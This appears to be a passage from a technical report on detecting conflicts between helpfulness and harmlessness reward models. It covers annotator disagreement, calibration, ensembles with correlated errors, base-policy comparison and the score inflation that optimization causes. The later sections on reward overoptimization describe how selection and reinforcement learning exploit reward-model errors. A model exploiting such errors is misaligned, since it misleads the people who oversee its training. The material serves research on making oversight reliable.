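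There are different reasons a harmlessness model might give two responses equal chances of being judged less harmful. The responses may be equally harmless, as two recipes for lentil soup would be. The model may know too little to judge them, for example if one involves a rare drug interaction that any pharmacist would recognise. Or people may be divided, with half objecting to an answer that lets an adult take a risk with her own medicine.

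In each case the stated probability can be perfectly calibrated and the conflict probability is 50%, but the developer should respond differently to each. Equally harmless soup recipes don't involve a value conflict. The drug question needs a better model or an expert. If people are divided about the medicine, the answer may involve a trade-off by some people's standards but not by others', and more expert labels won't resolve that disagreement.

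### How often annotators disagree, and why

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such divisions are in two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could prefer one response slightly or significantly, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. The study included the high-disagreement pairs that the usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

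They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had only slight preferences or called a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes of the divergence into ten categories. A pair could have several causes.

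| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because of limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
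| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements come from differences in taste or interpretation, not carelessness. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other 53, and people reasonably disagreed about which response was better. The samples were small, and the three researchers who labelled them agreed only moderately on the causes, so the percentages are rough.

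Some of these splits between annotators may reflect value conflicts. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says that physical discipline is not acceptable. Annotators may choose differently depending on whether they care more about following the request or preventing harm. They gave one overall judgement, so the data don't show whether they would have agreed on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A dispute about length can also split the votes just as evenly, without any conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

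### Reward models stay decisive when people are split

Ideally, a reward model's margin between two responses would shrink when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models they trained from Llama 3 8B and with two large public ones. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined annotator scores had an average margin of 1.57 when annotators agreed, and still 1.34 when each response had annotators who significantly preferred it. The margin fell to 0.86 when most annotators called a tie. On MultiPref, a large Skywork reward model gave one response an average 76% probability of being preferred even when most annotators called a tie, compared with 84% when they shared a clear preference.

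Training the Bradley-Terry model for MultiPref on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote made it less confident but didn't help it pick out the divisive pairs. Its average probability fell from 79% to 67% on pairs with a shared preference and from 66% to 58% on ties.

Zhang and colleagues measured that ability with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a method rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small margin as a sign of division.

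| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing. A large margin is therefore no sign that people agree, which weakens the case for flagging only large margins. A conflict probability from two such models could also be close to 100% for a pair on which the population is evenly split.

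### Predicting the split itself

The last two rows of the table are distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The first kind predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and uses them to predict the share of annotators who would cast each vote. A difference in score below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the predicted shares to match the actual votes. A pair counts as more divisive if the means are close together and the standard deviations are large.

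The second kind predicts what share of annotators will give each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. On each dataset, the better distributional model had an AUROC about 0.16 higher than ordinary Bradley-Terry models. Accuracy stayed about the same for the first kind and was slightly lower for the second.

Detection does improve, but it remains weak. If the divisiveness ratings follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.648 means that a threshold that flags half of the divisive pairs would also flag about 30% of the pairs with high agreement. Since divisive pairs are the minority, most flagged pairs would not be divisive.

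The method does better at finding extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used the second kind of model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive the responses were. They read the top 50 and found that the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse in 21, and that the task was unclear in 8. A model for a single objective may therefore help find conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. WildBench's judge, a language model that scores the responses, preferred the complying response in every compliance dispute. If such a judge labels training data, its labels favor compliance in these conflicts without recording that the conflicts existed.

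In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) represent a divided population with several weighted reward functions. If 70% of annotators prefer response 1, then functions holding 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. They add the functions one at a time, training each to correct the remaining gap between the predicted and actual vote shares. On four datasets, two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks the majority's choice could. This baseline is weak, because a single model that outputs probabilities could also match a 70% share.

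They also point out that infinitely many populations could produce the same vote shares, which limits what one can learn about value conflicts from separate votes on each objective. If half of all people find response 1 more helpful and half find it more harmless, nobody faces a trade-off when the two halves are the same people, and everybody does when they are opposite halves. This is the 0% to 100% range from the earlier table, applied to people. Finding the real figure requires the same person to judge both objectives, but using different people is safer for estimating the reward models' errors. A developer who wants both the real figure and the error estimates therefore needs both kinds of labels.

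### Training judges to state the right share

Instead of reward models, developers often use a language model as a judge by prompting it to compare two responses. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained such judges to state the share of a population that would prefer response B. They tried two methods with the same number of labels. In the first, a judge learned from 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. In the second, it learned from 50,000 prompts with one label each, through reinforcement learning with the reward

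reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the annotator preferred B and 0 otherwise. If the true share is s, the average reward is highest when p equals s, so a judge gains nothing by exaggerating. This is why single votes are enough to teach it a share that no single vote contains.

The second method worked better. For a judge based on Gemma 2 9B, the mean squared error between the stated and actual shares fell from 0.126 to 0.076, and the ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.088. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.089 and the ECE from 0.185 to 0.102. But temperature scaling alone, which takes far fewer resources, gave the Gemma judge most of the gain in calibration, with a slightly lower ECE of 0.083 and a somewhat higher squared error of 0.084.

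Training also reduced position bias, the tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears. The Qwen judge gave the same verdict in both orders in 50% of cases before training and 90% after. This helps detect conflicts, because two judges that favour the same position will tend to agree regardless of the responses' content. Ordinary reward models don't have position bias, since they score each response separately.

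The study's main weakness is that its training and test labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, which may not disagree the way real people do. Li and colleagues also tested their judges on 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three human experts, and the Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time. But they measured only agreement and related scores on these pairs, so the results don't show how well the judges' probabilities match divided human opinion.

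### Calibrating to majority votes

Many datasets keep only the majority's choice, and calibrating to that choice can make probabilities less accurate. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo et al., 2026) demonstrates this with classifiers, which assign items to categories. In its simplest example, 70% of annotators give an ambiguous item one label and 30% give it another, so the majority label is always the first. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels then pushes the classifier toward 100% confidence. Its ECE fell from 3.3% to 1.1% against majority labels, which looks like an improvement, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% against individual annotators' labels.

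The paper reports the same problem in real data. ChaosNLI has 100 human judgements per item on whether one sentence follows from another. After temperature scaling on majority labels, one language model had an ECE of 10.6% against individual judgements. Calibrating on the full set of judgements reduced this to 3.2%, and calibrating on just one randomly chosen judgement per item reduced it to 2.8%. More flexible corrections fitted to majority labels did no better than temperature scaling, because majority labels leave out how much the annotators disagreed.

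The same risk applies to reward models, though Tao and colleagues didn't study them. Suppose that 70% of people find response 1 more helpful and 30% find it more harmless. If different people judge each objective, their labels conflict 58% of the time. Two models fitted to majority votes would output probabilities near 100% for helpfulness and 0% for harmlessness, which gives a conflict probability near 100%. If 70% prefer response 1 on both objectives, the labels conflict 42% of the time, but models fitted the same way would give a conflict probability near zero.

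The solution requires little extra work. Datasets with one label per pair already contain the right information on average, and for those with several labels per pair, it is enough to keep the individual votes.

### New kinds of prompts

Calibration on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee calibration on another. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8% for a reward model after fitting a correction on half of a benchmark and testing it on the other half. Shen and colleagues' ECE of 18.3% came from a benchmark unlike the training data, with no correction. The models and benchmarks differ, so one can't attribute the whole gap to unfamiliar prompts, but the 2.8% came from an easier test. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier work on language-model judges had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task transfers to another.

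The training method also makes a large difference to calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE on RewardBench of 26.7% for a baseline model and 5.2% for its own best model, which was also more accurate (90.9% against 69.6%). These figures concern whether responses are bad, normal or good, so they don't directly describe the probabilities for pairs. On RewardBench 2, Thies and colleagues likewise found that more accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated, so accuracy is a rough guide to calibration. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and precise instructions.

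A change in difficulty alone may upset calibration. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that language models are most overconfident on difficult tests and clearly underconfident on easy ones. They studied confidence in answers, but a similar pattern in reward models would distort conflict probabilities. Suppose two models always give their preferred response an 80% chance of being better, and are right 70% of the time on hard pairs and 90% on easy ones. On an equal mix, both are perfectly calibrated. When they prefer the same response, the formula gives a conflict probability of 32%. If their errors are independent, the correct figure is 42% on hard pairs and 18% on easy ones, so an audit of mostly hard prompts would miss more conflicts than its probabilities suggest.

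For helpfulness and harmlessness, unfamiliar prompts are often unavoidable. If a developer trains and calibrates each model on its own half of the Anthropic data, almost any pair will be unlike the data used for at least one of them. The harmlessness model's 12% for the ibuprofen answer would then come from a calibration that nobody had checked on ordinary medical questions.

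## Can several models per objective separate error from conflict?

With one reward model per objective, we can't tell whether a disagreement is a real conflict or an error. A common remedy for an unreliable measurement is to repeat it, in this case by training an ensemble of several reward models for each objective. Models of the same objective should agree except for their errors, so the disagreement among them gives an estimate of how large those errors are. If the ensembles for two objectives differ by clearly more than that, error becomes a less likely explanation.

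Disagreement within an ensemble tends to underestimate error, because the members share some errors, and shared errors don't show up as disagreement. Nearly all studies of this problem used ensembles for one objective, and they didn't test whether their results apply to conflict flags.

### A nested design

Statisticians call this design nested because each reward model belongs to only one objective. The theory comes from the study of exams and ratings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate second-language learners, separates errors that shift all scores up or down from errors that change the order of responses. Only errors that change the order matter for a conflict flag. The tutorial also notes that a given model reorders responses the same way on every run, so running one model many times doesn't expose this error. The developer has to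 repeat the measurement with different models.

Suppose a user asks how to fast for three days. Response 1 gives a detailed schedule, and response 2 gives a rougher one and suggests talking to a doctor first. A developer scores both responses with four reward models for each objective. The margins below are invented, and positive margins favour response 1.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
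| Margins | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7, 1.3 | −0.2, 0.3, −0.6, −0.1 |
| Average | 1.00 | −0.15 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.129 | 0.185 |
| 95% interval | 0.59 to 1.41 | −0.74 to 0.44 |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of models. This formula assumes that the models' errors are independent. With four models, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way instead of the usual 2, because a standard deviation estimated from four values is imprecise.

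All four helpfulness models score response 1 higher, and the interval is clearly above zero. Only three of the four harmlessness models score response 2 higher, and the interval includes zero, so the developer shouldn't record a conflict. If the developer had picked one of these models per objective at random, 12 of the 16 possible pairs would have led them to record a conflict.

A large gap between the average margins for two objectives shows only that the two ensembles measure different things. It can occur even when both prefer the same response, one strongly and the other weakly. A rule that flags a pair when the gap exceeds what within-objective disagreement can explain can therefore flag pairs without a conflict. Here the gap is 1.15 and its standard error is 0.23, so the rule easily flags the pair, although the sign of the harmlessness margin is unknown. The rule also compares margins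 from different objectives, which may not be on a common scale.

It's safer to count a pair as a conflict only if the two average margins have opposite signs and each is further from zero than its own error can explain. Pairs that show neither clear conflict nor clear agreement, such as the fasting question, go into a third category, undecided.

Lee and colleagues tried two summary-quality models, which provides a small real example of using several models for one objective. Each disagrees with the faithfulness model on about 56% of pairs. This is reassuring about the overall rate, but it doesn't show that the disagreements fall on the same pairs. The two sets could overlap on as little as 13% of all pairs. A nested audit therefore has to compare the models pair by pair.

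### The error that disagreement misses

Afrin and Shihab split each model's error into a part c that all members of the ensemble share and a part u that belongs to one model. They do this for scores, but it works the same way for margins. If the parts are independent and there are J models, then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected variance between the models = Var(u)

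(The second line uses the ordinary sample variance, which divides by J − 1. Afrin and Shihab divide by J, which makes their measure of disagreement slightly smaller.)

Averaging the models reduces their unshared error, u, but not their shared error, c. Disagreement between the models depends only on u, so the usual standard error reflects Var(u)/J and leaves out Var(c), however large it is.

Let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors, which equals the shared part's fraction of the total error variance. Rearranging the two lines gives the factor by which the usual standard error is too small:

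true standard error / usual standard error = sqrt( (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

For the fasting question, suppose the errors within each ensemble correlate at 0.6. The variance of the harmlessness margins, 0.137, is then only 40% of each model's error variance, which is 0.342 in total, with 0.205 shared between models. The average margin has an error variance of 0.205 + 0.137/4, or 0.239, so its standard error is 0.49 instead of 0.185. If all true margins were equally plausible beforehand, the chance that response 2 is more harmless would drop from 76% to 61%.

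Adding more models would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error to 0.45, the square root of the shared variance. The usual formula would give a smaller and smaller estimate as models were added. With 100 models and the same spread, it would give 0.04, about a twelfth of the true standard error.

The helpfulness preference, which all four models share, also becomes less certain. Its standard error rises from 0.129 to 0.34, and the 95% interval becomes −0.09 to 2.09, which just includes zero.

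Developers can't detect a shared error from the scores alone, so they have to estimate ρ from an anchor such as human labels. Without that estimate, they can still calculate how large ρ would have to be to overturn a result. If a result is k times the required threshold, the break-even correlation is (k² − 1) / (k² + J − 1). The average helpfulness margin is 7.75 usual standard errors from zero, or 2.43 times the required 3.18, so its sign stays clear up to a correlation of 0.55. The harmlessness margin is below the threshold even at zero correlation.

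### How many independent models is an ensemble worth?

The same variances give an effective number of models, meaning the number of independent models whose average would be as accurate as the ensemble's:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Leslie Kish introduced this kind of correction for survey samples in 1965, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. The table shows how quickly the benefit of additional models shrinks as their correlation rises.

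| Error correlation | Effective number, 4 models | Effective number, 10 models | Limit with unlimited models | Usual standard error too small by a factor of (4 models) | The same with 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | No limit | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.39 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.1 | 9.5 |

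The effective number applies to a single model's total error variance, which a developer can measure only against an anchor. A developer might mistakenly apply it to the observed variance instead. In the fasting example, where the effective number is 1.43, dividing the observed variance of 0.137 by 1.43 rather than 4 gives a standard error of 0.31, which is still too small because the observed variance leaves out the shared error.

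When Afrin and Shihab audited real reward models, an ensemble of four had an effective number of about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. However, they measured errors against another learned model, the anchor, whose noise makes the errors look more alike than they are. The choice of anchor also matters a great deal, since two models they held out as possible anchors had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

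*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used better labels. Nine language models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the human majority. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a task closer to what reward models do, the nine were equivalent to 1.99.

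Hard items could make independent judges look correlated, because all judges make more mistakes on them. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. So the items' difficulty for people explains little of the observed correlation. The judges may still share a defensible minority reading of some ambiguous sentences, which Kohli's method counts as a shared mistake.

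Choosing models from different developers didn't help much. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. The effective number was lower with only the best judge from each developer (1.93) and with judges asked to reason step by step (1.94). The models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones are unlikely to be much more independent if Goel and colleagues are right that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

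Kohli's most useful result for a conflict audit is that the nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items on which they all agreed, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Suppose a developer has one such ensemble for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, with errors that are independent between the two. The developer flags a pair of responses only when each ensemble is unanimous and the two ensembles prefer opposite responses. If 10% of pairs really conflict, about 36% of the flags would be real conflicts. If the judges within each ensemble also erred independently, more than 99% would be.

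That calculation is probably too pessimistic for ordinary preference pairs. Many of Kohli's 1,000 items were ambiguous, since at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of them. The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of Kohli's items, compared with 92.7% on RewardBench. But the calculation shows why unanimity in both ensembles is much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

### Does disagreement show where the errors are?

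An ensemble that underestimates its errors could still be useful for ranking pairs. A developer could trust the conflict flags on pairs where models for the same objective disagree least and send the others to people. This works only if that disagreement is larger where the errors are larger.

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned several copies of one language model to predict which of two summaries people prefer. Each copy started with a different random final layer and trained on its own random half of the data. The ensemble's combined probabilities were well calibrated, but they mix uncertainty from people disagreeing about the summaries with uncertainty from the model having too little training data. Only the second should make the copies disagree.

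To measure the ensembles' error, Gleave and Irving needed to know the correct probabilities. They trained one model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and generated new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on a subset of these labels and compared each ensemble's disagreement about a pair with its error on that pair. The rank correlation was 0.25 for ensembles of 3 models and peaked at 0.36 with 42 models. Disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

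Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty wouldn't have a correlation of 1 with error, because a model can be uncertain about a pair and happen to be right. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the spread between models. With four models, a measured standard deviation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value from 0.21 to 1.38. A developer could get a steadier estimate by pooling the spread over many similar pairs, but could then no longer pick out individual pairs.

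Gleave and Irving also tested whether the ensemble could choose useful examples for people to label, which is called active learning. The system selected one pair for labeling from each batch of 16 random pairs, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the pair the models disagreed on most worked no better than choosing at random, and two other selection methods also failed to beat random choice. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's models were too similar because they all started from the same language model. Their models were small and they tested only summaries, so the exact figures may not hold for current reward models.

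Later studies in other areas suggest that disagreement is informative under some conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five models that predict how a simulated environment will develop. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their error in situations like those a trained system would encounter, but only 0.027 when actions were random. If reward models behave similarly, an ensemble's disagreement would be least useful on unfamiliar prompts, such as medical questions given to a harmlessness ensemble trained only on attacks.

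More encouragingly, *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a language model gave the same answer each time it was asked a question, other models disagreed more with that answer when it was wrong, so comparing models caught some confident mistakes that repeated sampling missed. Similarly, in Kohli's data, the majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and only 63.1% of the rest. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable warning sign of error, though agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy.

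### What the models in an ensemble share

An ensemble can only reveal errors caused by something that varies between its members. Training many full reward models is expensive, so developers often vary only a small part of the model.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models that shared everything except the final layer. The models still disagreed substantially, and the variance of their scores for the same response was typically above 3 on four parts of RewardBench. Different arbitrary constants in the models' scores can't be the only cause, because the score margin between two responses also varied substantially across models.

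Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as real variation in what the models learned. Part of it may instead be left over from the random starting values, because the final layers were trained for only half a pass through the data. Disagreement can therefore overstate one kind of error. It can also miss another, because all ten layers read the same internal representation of the text. If that representation doesn't distinguish a sound warning from a needless one, none of the layers can.

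*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model
- an ensemble of adapters, which are small trainable additions throughout the language model
- a single model with some of its units randomly switched off on each run
- a single final layer with a calculated range of plausible weights

The tests covered three preference datasets and language models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although the adapter and switching methods were tested only up to 4 billion. The score rewarded confident correct rankings and penalized confident wrong ones. The single layer with a range of weights scored best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better on UltraFeedback.

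The language model's size and prior training mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general language model, the other two methods did better. The score improved less with each increase in model size, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

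This advice is useful for building one good ensemble, but it doesn't show how well the ensemble detects its own errors. The score partly rewards accuracy, and a better starting point makes all members more accurate but also gives them the same mistakes. *RewardUQ* reports small errors, below 0.01, for the upper and lower limits of the predicted probabilities. But that measure penalizes a limit only if the true rate falls outside it, so very wide, uninformative limits would also score well.

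Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement a shared history removes. They studied language models that predict text, not reward models. They let several copies branch off from a partly trained model, continued training each on the same remaining data in a different order, and compared the copies with models trained separately from the start. Branching halfway through training removed about 63% of the disagreement. By extrapolation, branching with a tenth of the training left would remove about 82%. (Their measure behaves like a variance, so the corresponding standard deviations fall by about 39% and 58%.)

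Adapters did worse than full copies at preserving disagreement. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained both from a model that was five eighths of the way through training, the adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as the full copies. Combined with their formula for branching, this means that adapters kept roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between fully separate models.

Reward models usually start from an already trained language model, so these results suggest that most ensembles of reward models miss a large part of their uncertainty. The comparison isn't exact, because reward models learn a new task after branching from the shared model and may come to differ in new ways. A developer could start each member from a separately pretrained language model, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, but the members would still share any errors in the labels.

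Training the models in an ensemble to disagree doesn't solve the problem either. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized agreement, disagreement rose, but the individual models got worse, which cancelled most of the benefit. In a conflict audit, such a penalty would widen the intervals and move pairs into the undecided category without making the remaining flags more reliable.

### The base model as a second opinion

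A different approach is to compare a reward model with the language model that developers plan to train with it, which Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) call the base policy in *Targeting Misalignment*. They argue that if the base policy is already capable, the responses to which it assigns high probability are usually reasonable. Strong disagreement between the two models may therefore mean that the reward model is wrong, and a person should check.

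Their method samples several responses to a prompt and gives each a conflict score:

conflict score = | standardized reward − standardized log-probability |

Standardizing means subtracting the average over the sampled responses and dividing by the standard deviation. The score is high if the reward model rates a response much better or worse than expected from its probability under the base policy. A second measure, Kendall's tau, compares the two full rankings of the responses. It equals the share of response pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The method selects prompts where both measures show strong disagreement, gets new labels for the responses, retrains the reward model, and uses it to train the base policy.

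Liu, Khajavi and colleagues describe two explanations for a disagreement between a reward model and a base policy. The reward model may have learned something that the base policy hasn't, which they call complementary knowledge, or one or both may be wrong, which they call shared ignorance. In their safety experiment, they trained the reward model on eight categories of harm and the base policy on seven, with one in common. The reward model gave a high score to advice on hiding toxic waste, because neither model's training had covered environmental damage. It gave a low score to a response about military recruitment that insisted on informed consent.

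An ordinary ensemble could easily miss such errors. If every harmlessness model had trained on the same eight categories, they might all have rated the advice about toxic waste harmless. The base policy had different training, so its disagreement could flag the case. But Liu, Khajavi and colleagues note that it may have given the response a low probability for reasons unrelated to harm.

The next table gives their results at the strictest threshold for selecting responses. Another reward model supplied the new labels, and the same kind of model scored the results.

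| Training | Safety score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| New labels for random responses | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| New labels for high-conflict responses | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Labelling high-conflict responses worked better than labelling the same number of random ones. The results were similar when GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the advantage doesn't depend on using one model both to label and to evaluate. Gleave and Irving, by contrast, failed to beat random selection. The second opinion's different training may be one reason the results differ.

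A stricter threshold selects fewer responses, and the random comparison uses the same number. However, random labelling also improved as the number of labels fell, from 2.27 to −0.64 on safety and from 0.22 to 1.03 on helpfulness. Something other than the choice of responses must have contributed to the improvement, so the gain from one threshold to the next is hard to interpret.

The conflict score also doesn't correct for response length. A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so longer responses usually get lower values. A reward model that favours detailed answers would then disagree with the base policy simply because those answers are long.

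The larger difficulty for detecting value conflicts is that the base policy's probabilities reflect helpfulness, harmlessness, style and plain frequency all at once. In the medicine example, answer A gives a dose without warnings. The base policy may give it a high probability because people often answer that way. The helpfulness model would also score it high, while the harmlessness model would score it low. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues' method would treat the low harmlessness score as a possible error, although it could be correct evidence of a conflict.

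They also treat cases where the base policy and the reward model agree as low-risk, which depends on the two not making the same mistakes. Both of their models came from the same family, Pythia, and even Kohli's nine judges, which came from seven developers, were wrong on one in eleven unanimous items. A base policy is therefore most useful for choosing which flags a person should check first. The person still has to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a single overall preference wouldn't show whether the reward model was wrong or the objectives conflict.

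## What happens to the signal when a model is optimized against the rewards?

The conflict flags so far came from fixed sets of responses. But developers also use reward models to choose which response a user sees and to train the language model. Both uses favour responses with high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. Reward models therefore make more errors on optimized responses than on ordinary ones, and those errors can create false conflicts or hide real ones.

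### How selection picks out errors

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the starting model, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from a known formula for what perfect training would produce:

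new probability of y = old probability of y × exp( r(y) / λ ) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward score, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two equally good responses were equally likely before training, and the reward model scores one of them 1 point too high. That response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when λ is 1, and 7.4 times as likely when λ is 0.5.

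To see what this does to two objectives, suppose helpfulness and harmlessness agree completely on a prompt, so each response has a single true value for both. These values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each of the two reward models adds independent error, also with a variance of 1, which makes each model 75% accurate on random pairs. The table shows the average result of keeping the response with the highest helpfulness score.

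| Responses to choose from | Helpfulness score of the winner | Its harmlessness score | Its true value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Half of the gain in the helpfulness score is error. The harmlessness score is not inflated this way, because the developer did not select on that model's errors. With 16 responses, the one selected for helpfulness scores an average of 2.50 on helpfulness and 1.25 on harmlessness. If the developer selects on harmlessness instead, these averages are reversed. Both selected responses have the same average true value and the objectives never conflict, but the scores look like a one-for-one trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

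Such a pair also always gets a conflict flag if its two responses are different. One has the highest helpfulness score of the 16 and the other has the highest harmlessness score, so the two models must rank them in opposite orders. The same models would disagree on only a third of random pairs from the same pool.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, if true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the share of the score gain that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. This share doesn't depend on n, so choosing from more responses raises the true value and the inflation in the same proportion. Reinforcement learning gives the same split. With λ at 1, perfect training on the helpfulness score in the example would raise that score by 2, and the true value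 and the harmlessness score by 1 each.

### A bound on the inflation

The split describes one kind of error. Afrin and Shihab prove a bound that needs weaker assumptions. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of K responses, the average amount by which its score exceeds its true value is at most

sqrt( 2v log K )

plus any constant error that affects all responses to the prompt equally. The logarithm is the natural one, and v measures the spread of the errors (for bell-shaped errors, it is their variance). With v at 1, as in the example, the bound is 2.35 for 16 responses and 3.33 for 256. Sixteen times as many responses raise it by only 41%. The actual inflation in the table is 1.25 and 2.00, a little over half of what the bound allows.

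The bound also applies to an ensemble's average score, where v is the spread of the average's error. For four models with independent errors, v drops to 0.25 and the bound for 16 responses drops to 1.18. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the bound drops only to 1.97.

Afrin and Shihab study judges of a single objective, but their result also applies to a conflict flag when a developer has selected one of the two responses by its score on one objective. In the example, a helpfulness margin of 2 for a best-of-16 response could be pure inflation, while the same margin between two random responses would be decent evidence.

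The bound applies only if extreme errors are not much more common than they would be under a bell curve, and if the responses in the search have the spread of errors that v describes. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors keep that spread whatever the earlier scores were. They say it doesn't cover training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the language model keeps changing and this condition can fail.

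They also tested selection on maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges scored them. On 120 test problems, the average of all five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and its scores were less inflated. More elaborate ways of combining the judges selected no better than the plain average. The average picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one among the 32. Correct answers were rare in this test, and a stronger language model might give different results.

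### When the true objective gets worse

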